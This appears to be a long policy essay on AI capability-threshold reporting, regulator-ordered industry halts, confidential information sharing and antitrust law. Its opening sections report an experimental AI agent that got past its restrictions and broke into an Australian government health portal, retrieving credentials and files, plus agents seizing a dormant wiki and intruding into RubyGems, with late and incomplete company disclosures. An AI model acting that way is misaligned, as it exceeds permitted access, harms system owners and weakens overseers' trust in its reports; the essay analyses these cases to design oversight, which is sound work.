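The best-documented delay concerns Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending. During internal training and evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines found a way past its restrictions. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent first accessed the site on 18 June and OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September.

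Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. For roughly the first eight weeks of those 84 days, the company apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then took 29 days to tell the Australians.

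The notice went to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, uses for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, classified the incident as "low" impact, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

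The email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. By the end of the month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI listed credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics among the things the model had retrieved. It still said that no individual patient records were involved. Early reports will often contain such errors, so a regulator should require updates instead of waiting for a perfect account.

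A 29-day delay in reporting would be long enough to defeat a trigger. In the earlier timetable, a regulator needed 22 days from the report to the halt, and the nearest rival was 45 days behind. With the delay, the halt would begin on day 51, six days after the rival had reached the threshold.

The Australian case also shows that a regulator may have little chance of discovering an incident itself. Government systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Such an inquiry is reasonable after a break-in, but other companies will have noticed that the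 government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's own email, and that OpenAI then faced possible prosecution.

OpenAI has also not disclosed some behaviour that it considered too minor to report. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026 and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This looks more like a lenient reading than a cover-up, since the episode fell outside the company's own definition of what to disclose. In other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI acknowledged what had happened only after outsiders made it public.

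Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no explicit standard for such disclosures.

In some earlier cases, developers published test results only after release, or published only some of them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, short safety report about three weeks later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined a popular ranking in which users vote on the answers of anonymous models. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions and published only the scores they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Those companies wanted high scores, but a developer that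 wanted to avoid a halt could use the same freedom to publish only low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing model behaviour that goes against intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It came with six incident reports, none of them about the Australian case. The oldest incident dated from October 2025.

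Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). For cases that affect outsiders, the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

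This gives the firmest deadlines to the least serious cases. Delaying publication makes sense because details of an unfixed security hole would help attackers, but a developer could still notify a regulator confidentially on the first day. A trigger needs the shortest deadline for the most serious findings.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* adds that, the week before, the company had told the state of New South Wales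 about another intrusion within 48 hours. So a company can cut the delay from 29 days to two when it wants to, though OpenAI was under close public scrutiny at the time, and neither report led to a halt.

### Duties to test, and tests that developers cannot prepare for

Because skipped tests are easy to detect, a duty to test is probably the easiest remedy to enforce. The law could require a test before a developer uses a new model internally, again before release, and at set points during long training runs. It would have to name the abilities to test for and let the regulator add new ones quickly. Otherwise developers could comply fully without looking for unlisted dangers.

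A compulsory test also has to be hard to game. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers may train their models to pass, in which case the score would no longer measure the danger. They suggest keeping the test questions out of any training data, keeping parts of the method secret, and using long tests in which people interact with the model at several stages. A developer that fails an unseen test will find it harder to challenge the result, so the regulator could release the questions to the developer after a failure and write new ones.

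Random retests can expose both weak tests and withheld results. When a second team finds an ability that the developer missed, the regulator learns about the quality of that developer's testing and can retest its models more often. This would fit the evidence from environmental regulation that companies disclose more when they are under scrutiny. However, retesting is expensive, and a second team that relies on the developer's tools and instructions is likely to miss the same abilities.

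### Evaluators and employees inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could notice all four failures. They can see which tests staff cancelled and how much effort went into the rest, and they can attend the meetings where managers interpret ambiguous scores. The regulator would also depend less on self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves little where the authority already has people watching for violations, such as police at the roadside.

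Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access and may come to share its outlook. Banking, Amodei's model for the arrangement, has had this problem. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would having the regulator appoint and pay them.

When a company withholds a clear result, the regulator is most likely to hear of it from an employee, because several employees will know. If each of them independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 18 per cent for ten people and 64 per cent for 50. At 64 per cent, the fine needed under a common halt falls from 35 to about 11. A company could respond by telling fewer people, but a small group would find it hard to fix the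 model. Employees are less useful when the company never ran the test, since they may have nothing to report.

Protection from dismissal raises the 2 per cent, and a bounty might too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, someone whose report led to California's maximum fine would receive at most $300,000, which may be less than an engineer at a frontier developer would lose by leaving. On a fine of $3.5 billion, the bounty would be at least $350 million, enough to tempt someone to exaggerate. A fixed sum of a few million dollars seems more sensible. The regulator could also offer smaller bounties to outside researchers who show that a model has an ability the developer's tests missed.

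Legislators also have to decide how an employee's report affects the company's penalty. Angelucci and Han observe that leniency schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, whereas schemes for employees who report are rare and differ in how they penalize the company. One workable rule would give the company leniency only if it reported before any of its employees did. Managers would then have a reason to report quickly if they knew that, say, 50 people had seen the result.

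### Leniency for prompt reports and penalties for late ones

Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that the reduction in fines for self-reporting should be largest when the authority knows least, and should shrink as evidence accumulates. A developer that reports a finding within, say, three days would pay no fine, even if it had been slow to test. One that reports after a journalist has called would get little or no reduction. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, like those in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect developers from legal liability arising from what they report. These protections should cover the report and the test, but not harm the model has already done to others, just as the pilots' immunity excludes accidents.

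Leniency cannot remove the halt, however, which is the main loss in the game. The government could make up the difference by paying the reporting developer, and a payment of 7 would make reporting as attractive as silence even without a fine. But the payment would also reward a company that invented a finding, and the public would be paying a developer not to endanger them.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a deposit for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay in advance and get the money back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A compulsory deposit would solve the problem of fines too large to collect, but it would not raise the chance of discovery. A deposit of 35 would also be a heavy burden on a young company.

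The remaining option is to penalise a developer whenever somebody later finds a dangerous ability that it had not reported, whether or not it knew. This reaches all four failures, and the regulator does not have to prove what managers had in mind. Take a developer whose test detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time, and keep the 20 per cent chance of later discovery. If the test costs 0.1 and one model in ten is dangerous, the developer gains by testing and reporting when

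0.1 × 0.9 × (0.2F − 7) ≥ 0.1,

which requires a fine of about 41. This is only slightly more than the 35 needed to make a developer report what it already knows, and it also gives the developer a reason to look.

A company that tested carefully and missed the danger would sometimes pay the same fine as one that never tested. Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for a developer that ran every required test properly and handed over the raw results, but the developer would then have less reason to go beyond those tests. A reduced penalty is probably better for abilities that have a reliable common test, and a full penalty for abilities that only the developer knows how to test for. Neither penalty would deter a company that expects to be bankrupt by the time anyone discovers the danger, and a fine is of little use after a catastrophe. For the worst dangers, the regulator would therefore have to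 rely on tests and evaluators that can find the ability before the developer releases the model.

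## Sharing the finding with regulators and rivals in confidence

To turn one developer's finding into an industry-wide pause, the regulator has to tell rivals what to stop and what to test for, warn the agencies that would respond to an attack, and give the public reasons for the halt. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some parts of the finding could help someone else build the same dangerous capability. The regulator therefore has to give each recipient only the parts it needs.

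### Who needs which part

Kolt and colleagues would send details of how a developer builds and trains its models only to governments. They would also share test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards with other developers and independent experts. They concede that these categories overlap. The overlap makes a threshold finding harder to share, because the elicitation method (the prompts, software tools and extra training that testers used to bring out the ability) is both evidence of the danger and a guide to reproducing it.

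The table makes a finer division for a trigger.

| Recipient | Fact of a finding | Risk domain | Test | Elicitation method | Model details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator and second testing team** | Immediately | In full | Questions and raw results | In full | Access to the exact version tested |
| **Rival developers** | When the freeze begins | Enough to know what to stop | The regulator's team runs it on their models | Stays with the regulator's team | Only a shared cause, if known |
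| **Other agencies** | After a first look | Specific enough to prepare defences | A summary of the result | Only if a defence depends on it | None |
| **Appeal body** | When someone appeals | In full | In full, under seal | In full, under seal | Whatever the dispute concerns |
| **Public** | When the halt begins | In general terms, such as "biology" | Type of test, pass mark and error rate | None | Names of the restricted models |

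The regulator's own team can run the common test at each rival company, so rivals never hold the questions or learn the elicitation method. If a rival fails and the questions are too dangerous to release afterwards, the rival could appoint an outside expert to examine the test and argue about it before the appeal body. The expert would not be allowed to describe the test to the company.

Other agencies need to know what to defend. A health agency might ask companies that make DNA to order to watch for certain sequences, and a cybersecurity agency might get software makers to fix the flaws a model has found. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending each kind of information to the agency that specialises in it. They want a government recipient that can keep secrets, understand what it receives, act on it and remain impartial, and they expect governments to need time to develop all four qualities.

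The public needs to be able to judge whether the regulator stops companies on good evidence. The regulator can make this possible without describing the AI's ability in detail by publishing a notice that states the legal power it used, the type of test and the test's error rate. It could also publish a yearly count of the findings it received, confirmed and rejected, and release the fuller record once defences are in place.

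Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute their own. This encourages companies to join a voluntary scheme and stops others from free-riding. This rule would not suit a halt notice, which has to reach every covered developer, including one that has never reported anything and may not know what to look for.

A public announcement would inform attackers as well as rivals, and direct contact between competitors creates legal risks. Alaga and Schuett also suggest telling rivals through a third party, which can remove details before passing the news on. A regulator would therefore be the best messenger if it can protect confidential information.

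Timing matters too, because anyone told before the halt could leak the finding. Suppose 35 people at the reporting developer and the regulator know about it, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking it before the halt. The chance of a leak is 1 − 0.998^35, or about 7 per cent. If the regulator tells another 115 people at rival companies and other agencies, the chance rises to about 26 per cent. An industry-wide freeze during the check makes some of this added risk unavoidable, but the first notice can be limited to which steps to suspend and until when.

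### What a description gives away

True information that can cause harm if it spreads is often called an information hazard. The elicitation method is the clearest example, since someone could try it on another model. But even people who hear only about the finding learn that the ability is achievable.

Suppose a criminal group is thinking of adapting an open-weight model to help it break into banks. The attempt would cost 10 and bring in 30 if it worked. If the group thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of success, it expects to earn 6 and does not try. If news of a finding raises its estimate to 80 per cent, it expects to earn 24 and goes ahead, although the news contained no instructions. (These figures are invented.)

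The regulator cannot hide a halt for long, because thousands of employees would notice that training had stopped, but it can keep the public description general. Announcing "a cybersecurity finding" would help potential attackers much less than naming the kind of software the model can attack.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu without the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers had made the virus spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists with a good reason to see the details were supposed to get them separately, but the government had no workable system for sharing them. Partly for that reason, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. An AI regulator would need to set up its confidential channel before the first finding.

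### Trade secrets

A developer's test questions, training methods and unreleased results can all be trade secrets. Under American law, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information normally stays protected when the owner gives it to a regulator in confidence, and federal officials who disclose it without authority can go to prison.

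The harder case is a regulator that deliberately uses one company's secrets to test another's models. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that companies had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed or used data it had explicitly promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data that a company submitted knowing the law allowed such use. A trigger statute should therefore state from the start that the regulator may use a reported test on rival models.

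The pesticide law also makes later applicants pay for relying on an earlier company's data. A similar rule for AI would make rivals share the cost of the test that led to the pause. The payment would be small compared with the value of a lost lead, but it would slightly reduce what a developer loses by reporting.

Rivals should not learn how far ahead the reporting developer is or when it had planned its next release. They don't need either fact to obey a halt, and both would help them compete once the halt ended. A regulator that caps a follower's training at the leader's level can give that follower a target score without revealing the leader's plans.

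### Share prices and securities law

The nearest precedent for competing companies having to keep a shared secret comes from computer chips. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most modern processors. The companies kept the secret for seven months while they and their largest customers prepared fixes. Press reports forced them to announce the flaws on 3 January 2018, six days early. Intel had not told US cybersecurity officials, who learned of the flaws from the news.

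Intel's shares fell by about 3 per cent that day and AMD's rose by about 5 per cent. Investors evidently expected AMD to gain from Intel's trouble, much as a developer's rivals gain when it pauses alone. An industry-wide pause would reduce that advantage, but it could lower the share prices of every developer and of the companies that sell them chips. Intel's chief executive had sold shares worth about $39 million in November 2017, months after the company learned of the flaws. Intel said the sale was unrelated.

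American law does not require a listed company to publish all important information immediately. Companies must disclose certain events within four business days, including major cybersecurity incidents, but a dangerous result in a closed test is not a cybersecurity incident. Stock exchange rules go further, generally calling for prompt disclosure of news likely to move the share price, but they allow companies to keep some matters confidential. A company can therefore keep a threshold finding secret for a while, provided that it does not mislead investors.

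That condition can be hard to meet. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its size. If a finding has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a halt that would reduce a developer's value by 6 per cent, the expected loss is 3 per cent, which many investors would want to know about. The developer could stay silent, but it could not truthfully tell investors that its next model was on schedule. It also could not safely describe a halt as merely possible if it had already reported the finding that would cause one.

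Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a dispute of this kind after Google found in 2018 that a fault in its social network Google+ had exposed users' data. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those statements, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The rules are strictest for a company selling shares to the public, which makes Anthropic's 2026 flotation relevant. Investors can sue over a serious omission that makes the offering document misleading, and the company is liable even if it did not intend to deceive. A developer that made a threshold finding during an offering would probably have to disclose it, postpone the sale or remove any claim that depended on the model. This gives the developer another reason to delay testing until after the sale, so the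 regulator has another reason to set the test dates itself.

Secrecy also creates opportunities for insider trading, both at the company that made the finding and at its rivals. An engineer at a rival who receives a freeze notice could bet against a chip maker's shares. In a similar case in 2024, a jury found a drug-company employee liable for using confidential news about his employer to buy options in a comparable company. Everyone who receives a notice should have to stop trading in the affected companies, and the regulator should keep a list of recipients.

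A trigger could copy the delay provision in the cybersecurity disclosure rule. The US attorney general can delay a company's announcement for 30 days, and then extend the delay, if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The 22 days from report to halt in the earlier timetable would fit within the first 30 days. When the halt begins, the regulator should publish the order after the markets close, so that all investors learn of it at the same time.

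### A private pause under American antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, the outcome for a pacing agreement depends on which of two tests a court applies. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price-fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, whose only purpose is to limit production.

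A promise by several developers to stop training looks like a restriction on output. Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save it if a court classed it as a naked restraint of trade. A court might respond as the Supreme Court did in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cite. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and left that argument to Congress.

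The form of the agreement matters. Holland & Knight contrast companies that agree to slow down together with companies that fund safety research jointly but set their own timetables. Coordinated pausing falls between the two. Its supporters could argue that it should be judged under the rule of reason because the pause is a necessary part of a joint testing programme, and tests achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. The pause would also stop only certain work, for a limited time and after a specific finding. But no developer could be confident of winning. Penalties include triple damages and, in criminal cases, fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison for individuals.

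In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. They settled without a trial. AI developers who agreed to pause would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, which would matter under the rule of reason but perhaps not under the per se test.

### Why an intermediary does not remove the risk

Alaga and Schuett hope that passing the news through a third party would ease the antitrust problem, because it reduces direct contact between competitors. But American courts recognise "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub). Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Risks to Firms Lurk Inside Some AI Pricing Algorithms* describes this risk for competing companies that use the same supplier of pricing software. Steptoe's *antitrust and ai agreements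 beyond price fixing* extends the risk to other sensitive information, because the output of a shared AI tool can reveal rivals' business strategies.

A mutual auditor could become a hub in the same way. If the auditor tells developer B only that a certain test found a dangerous ability, B has a technical warning and can decide for itself what to do. If the auditor also tells B that A and C will stop when B does, it has arranged a joint restriction on output. That assurance makes a voluntary pause attractive to B, but it also creates the legal danger.

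The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission drew a similar distinction in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns because technical information about threats is very different from information about prices, output or business plans. American, British and European authorities were more wary in a joint statement in July 2024, warning that algorithms could let competitors "share competitively sensitive information", according to Bloomberg Law's *Practical Protections to Guard Against AI-Powered Algorithm Risk*. Both statements concerned other kinds of sharing, but together they suggest that developers could exchange test results more safely than release dates.

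### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects companies that do research together from antitrust liability. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss instead of three times that amount.

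A joint programme to write and run dangerous-capability tests could probably qualify under the Act, but a pause probably could not. The Act excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information, and each developer's own training runs are outside the venture. The Act would therefore cover the part of coordinated pausing that carries the least antitrust risk.

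Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue over a planned arrangement. The letter would reassure them about the government, but it would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei accepts that some useful coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. His proposal to place evaluators inside companies needs neither, because each company can admit them on its own.

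### Article 101 of the EU treaty

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit or control production, technical development or investment. It therefore describes a private pause more directly than the Sherman Act does. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

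In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over such an agreement. The two companies and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. As with the American carmakers, the agreement held back a technology that would have protected the public.

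Article 101 allows exceptions if the companies show that their agreement brings economic or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable and that substantial competition remains. Developers could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits everyone. They would find it hardest to show that substantial competition remains, because a pause works best when every leading developer joins it, but they could argue that they would still compete with their existing products.

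### Why a government order is different

A developer that obeys a binding order has not agreed to anything with its rivals. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld rent controls because the city had imposed them. Landlords who set the same rents together would have broken the Sherman Act. European law similarly exempts conduct that legislation requires, provided that the companies have no real choice.

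A request from the regulator protects rivals less than an order would. Under one reading of Alaga and Schuett's legal scheme, the regulator only asks rivals to suspend their work. Each developer can lawfully decide on its own to comply. But if developers call one another to confirm that everyone will stop, they may have made an agreement, and the regulator's approval would not necessarily protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval of a scheme gave no immunity.

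State governments have more room to restrict competition than companies do, but a state that lets companies write the terms must have a clear policy of replacing competition and must actively supervise the result. The state lawmakers' pacing framework would have trouble meeting these requirements if the companies negotiated the thresholds and no public body reviewed them. Under an industry-wide trigger, the regulator would set the terms itself.

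Even with an order in force, developers could break competition law by discussing with each other when they plan to restart or what they will release afterwards. The regulator should deal with each company separately and publish any guidance that applies to them all.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers already have a confidential channel of their own. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards, and threats, such as attempts to steal them. A threshold finding would fit the agreement's third category, "capabilities of concern",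 which includes weapons-related abilities, hacking and autonomous action.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. They may, for instance, write better tests, strengthen safeguards or change internal policies. A member that heard of a rival's finding could therefore test its own model and decide to pause. The Forum designed the system to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

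The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and safety protocols. These examples are encouraging, but most concern weaknesses a company can fix, and none is the kind of finding that could make rivals stop training. The Forum also has an interest in presenting a voluntary system as a success.

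The agreement could carry a halt notice only if it required members to share a threshold finding by a deadline and included a regulator. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. It also hopes to admit more companies, since a notice sent only to the six members would miss xAI and every Chinese developer. A regulator could use the Forum's secure systems to deliver an order to members, as long as it contacted all other developers directly.

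The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report, and the prospect of a halt would deter them more. Legislators could therefore let members exchange suspicious results without legal consequences, but require companies to report any result that meets the statutory threshold to the regulator, whether or not they have shared it with the Forum.

### Confidential reports under state law

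California's Senate Bill 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of the risks of using AI models internally from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. Before it passes an incident report to another public body, it must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Developers may redact the documents they publish, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years.

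These rules would protect a threshold finding reasonably well when it is shared with the state and then with other agencies, but the law gives the state no way to share it with rival developers. A legislature would have to let the Office send rivals a limited notice, require them to keep it confidential, and penalise anyone who used it to improve a product. The legislature could also apply the redaction rule to the public notice, so that the regulator would publish a redacted order and keep the full version for a court.

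### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that voluntarily exchange technical information about cyberattacks. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code (2024) defines to include methods of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability. If a model discovered a new way to break into bank software, its developer could share that method under the Act. A general statement that the model is good at hacking fits the definition less well, and a finding about biological weapons does not fit at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

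The Act's protection is broad within its scope. Under the U.S. Code, competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. Trade secrets that a company gives the government stay protected, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. Companies are also protected from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.

Two restrictions would prevent developers from using the Act for a halt notice. The U.S. Code excludes information about "future competitive planning" from the antitrust exemption, so developers could exchange an attack method but not their plans to stop training. Governments also may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. They may use it to develop rules on protecting information systems and to prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm, but an order to stop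 otherwise lawful training would probably still count as forbidden regulation. A developer that sent its finding to the government only under this Act could therefore make it harder for the government to act on it.

Congress could add AI capabilities to the Act's definition, allow the regulator to use information about them in a halt order, and require developers to share it. But companies participate because the Act does not require them to share anything and the government will not use what they share to regulate them. The last two changes would remove those protections. A separate statute would be a better place for the compulsory report. The Act does not affect reporting duties under other laws, so a developer could report its finding to the AI regulator under the new statute and send the attack method to software makers under the Act.

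The government is already building a channel for the second purpose, the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which brings companies and critical infrastructure operators together with agencies to find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. Industry associations say the clearinghouse depends on the 2015 Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). If a hacking finding led to a halt, the clearinghouse could help defenders repair their software during that time.

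The Act has been renewed only for short periods. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed twice before President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The renewal protected companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on it at the time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap measure kept the protections in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns. If a finding came during another lapse, a developer's lawyers might advise it to wait before warning anyone, so a trigger statute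 would need permanent protections of its own.

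## Using a report to hold back competitors

A developer that reports a threshold finding loses time and money, but its rivals may lose more. Some developers would therefore have a reason to report a danger that doesn't exist, or to withhold a real finding until reporting it would hurt a competitor most. Alaga and Schuett foresee this temptation both for leaders and for laggards that want to catch up. They raise the laggard's case when discussing schemes in which each developer hires its own auditor and a failed test by any auditor stops everyone. A laggard could then look for the auditor most likely to fail its model.

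### Who gains from which halt

A common halt preserves the gaps between developers, which favors the leader. But the leader also loses money while idle, so it profits from a halt only in fairly special conditions. Suppose A has the best model on the market, which brings in an extra 3 units a month, and B is about to release one just as good. If a four-month halt costs A 10 units but blocks B's release, A keeps the extra 12 units and gains 2 overall. If the advantage were worth only 2 units a month, A would lose 2 overall. A leader therefore has the strongest motive when it is about to lose its lead, and it benefits only if the halt covers releases as well as training.

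A laggard gains from a halt only if it may keep working or if the halt interrupts a rival's larger training run. Otherwise it loses 10 and gets nothing in return. It might be allowed to keep working if the dangerous ability appeared in a small specialised model and its main model was too weak for the order to cover. A halt might also catch the leader halfway through a very large training run while the laggard was waiting for a new data centre to open. Both companies would have to stop for four months, but the laggard would have had little to train on anyway and could spend the time studying the leader's released models.

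Under a stop-at-threshold rule, neither company could use its own report to hold back the other, because the report would stop only the developer that made it. A trigger creates the opportunity for abuse because it lets one developer's report stop the others, which is also what makes it useful.

### A laggard's false report

Suppose closing the gap is worth 18 to a laggard and its own halt costs it 10. A false report that succeeds then brings a gain of 8. If q is the chance that somebody exposes the lie and P is the penalty, the report stops paying when

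8 − qP < 0, or P > 8/q.

With a 40 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed 20. If a real pause cost the laggard $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, far more than any of the state laws allows.

Alaga and Schuett rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to expose manipulation. They argue that faking a finding would take several teams, whose leaders could not trust everyone involved to keep quiet. If each employee has a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, as assumed earlier, about 25 people would have to be involved for the chance of exposure to reach 40 per cent. With ten people, the chance is 18 per cent and the penalty needed rises to about 44. Small companies would therefore need to face larger penalties, which they are less able to pay.

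### A true report at a chosen moment

Suppose instead that the laggard's finding is real. On 1 March it confirms that its model can break into banks. It has heard that the leader will start a huge training run on 1 April, so it waits until 2 April to report. A second team repeats the result, and the signed report is entirely accurate.

Nobody can expose a lie here, so q is zero and no penalty for lying is large enough to deter the developer. The regulator could punish the delay, but the developer can say that it spent March repeating the test, as careful developers do. The developer could also have postponed the test so that it had no finding to report in March. Because the danger is real, the regulator can't ignore the report even though the motive was bad.

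American antitrust law would probably not help either, because companies are generally free to ask the government for action that hurts their competitors. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit loses this protection as a sham only if it is objectively baseless, and that courts consider the company's motive only after finding that it is. A report that survives replication is not baseless, so a court would probably not reach the developer's motive.

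A developer can manufacture a true finding by training a model on dangerous material until it reaches the threshold. The best defence is for the regulator to investigate how the model gained the ability, because the pause order should not cover rivals if the cause was the reporting developer's own data. Compulsory test dates and a reporting deadline that runs from the first raw result would remove much of a developer's control over when it reports.

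### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this kind of strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more. Suppose a new product standard adds 1 to a company's cost per unit and 3 to its competitors', and the price goes up by 2. The company then earns 1 more per unit. Unlike a company that cuts prices to ruin a rival, it doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out of business. The paper gives compulsory product standards as an example, because a dominant firm may be able to meet them at almost no cost.

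A halt of the same length can cost some companies more than others. A company with a large advertising business can withstand four idle months more easily than one that depends on investors' money.

American drug makers provide the best-documented parallel. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refuse an action, and brand-name drug makers have used these petitions to ask for more tests before the agency approves a cheaper generic version. In *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016), Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed a generic. Brand-name companies filed 92 per cent of them, and the FDA denied 92 per cent. About two-fifths arrived in the last six months before a patent or other exclusive right ran out, and the agency denied nearly all of those.

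A company whose petition is denied may have been sincerely wrong about the risk, but the timing of the petition is harder to explain innocently.

Congress had already tried to stop the abuse in 2007. Under its rules, a petition may hold up a generic only if the FDA finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. The petitioner must certify that it has included any unfavourable evidence it knows of, and must state when it first learned the facts it relies on. The petitions Carrier and Minniti studied all came after these rules, so the signed statements evidently did not deter companies from filing. Requiring the FDA to make its own finding probably did more to limit the harm, because a petition could no longer delay a competitor by itself.

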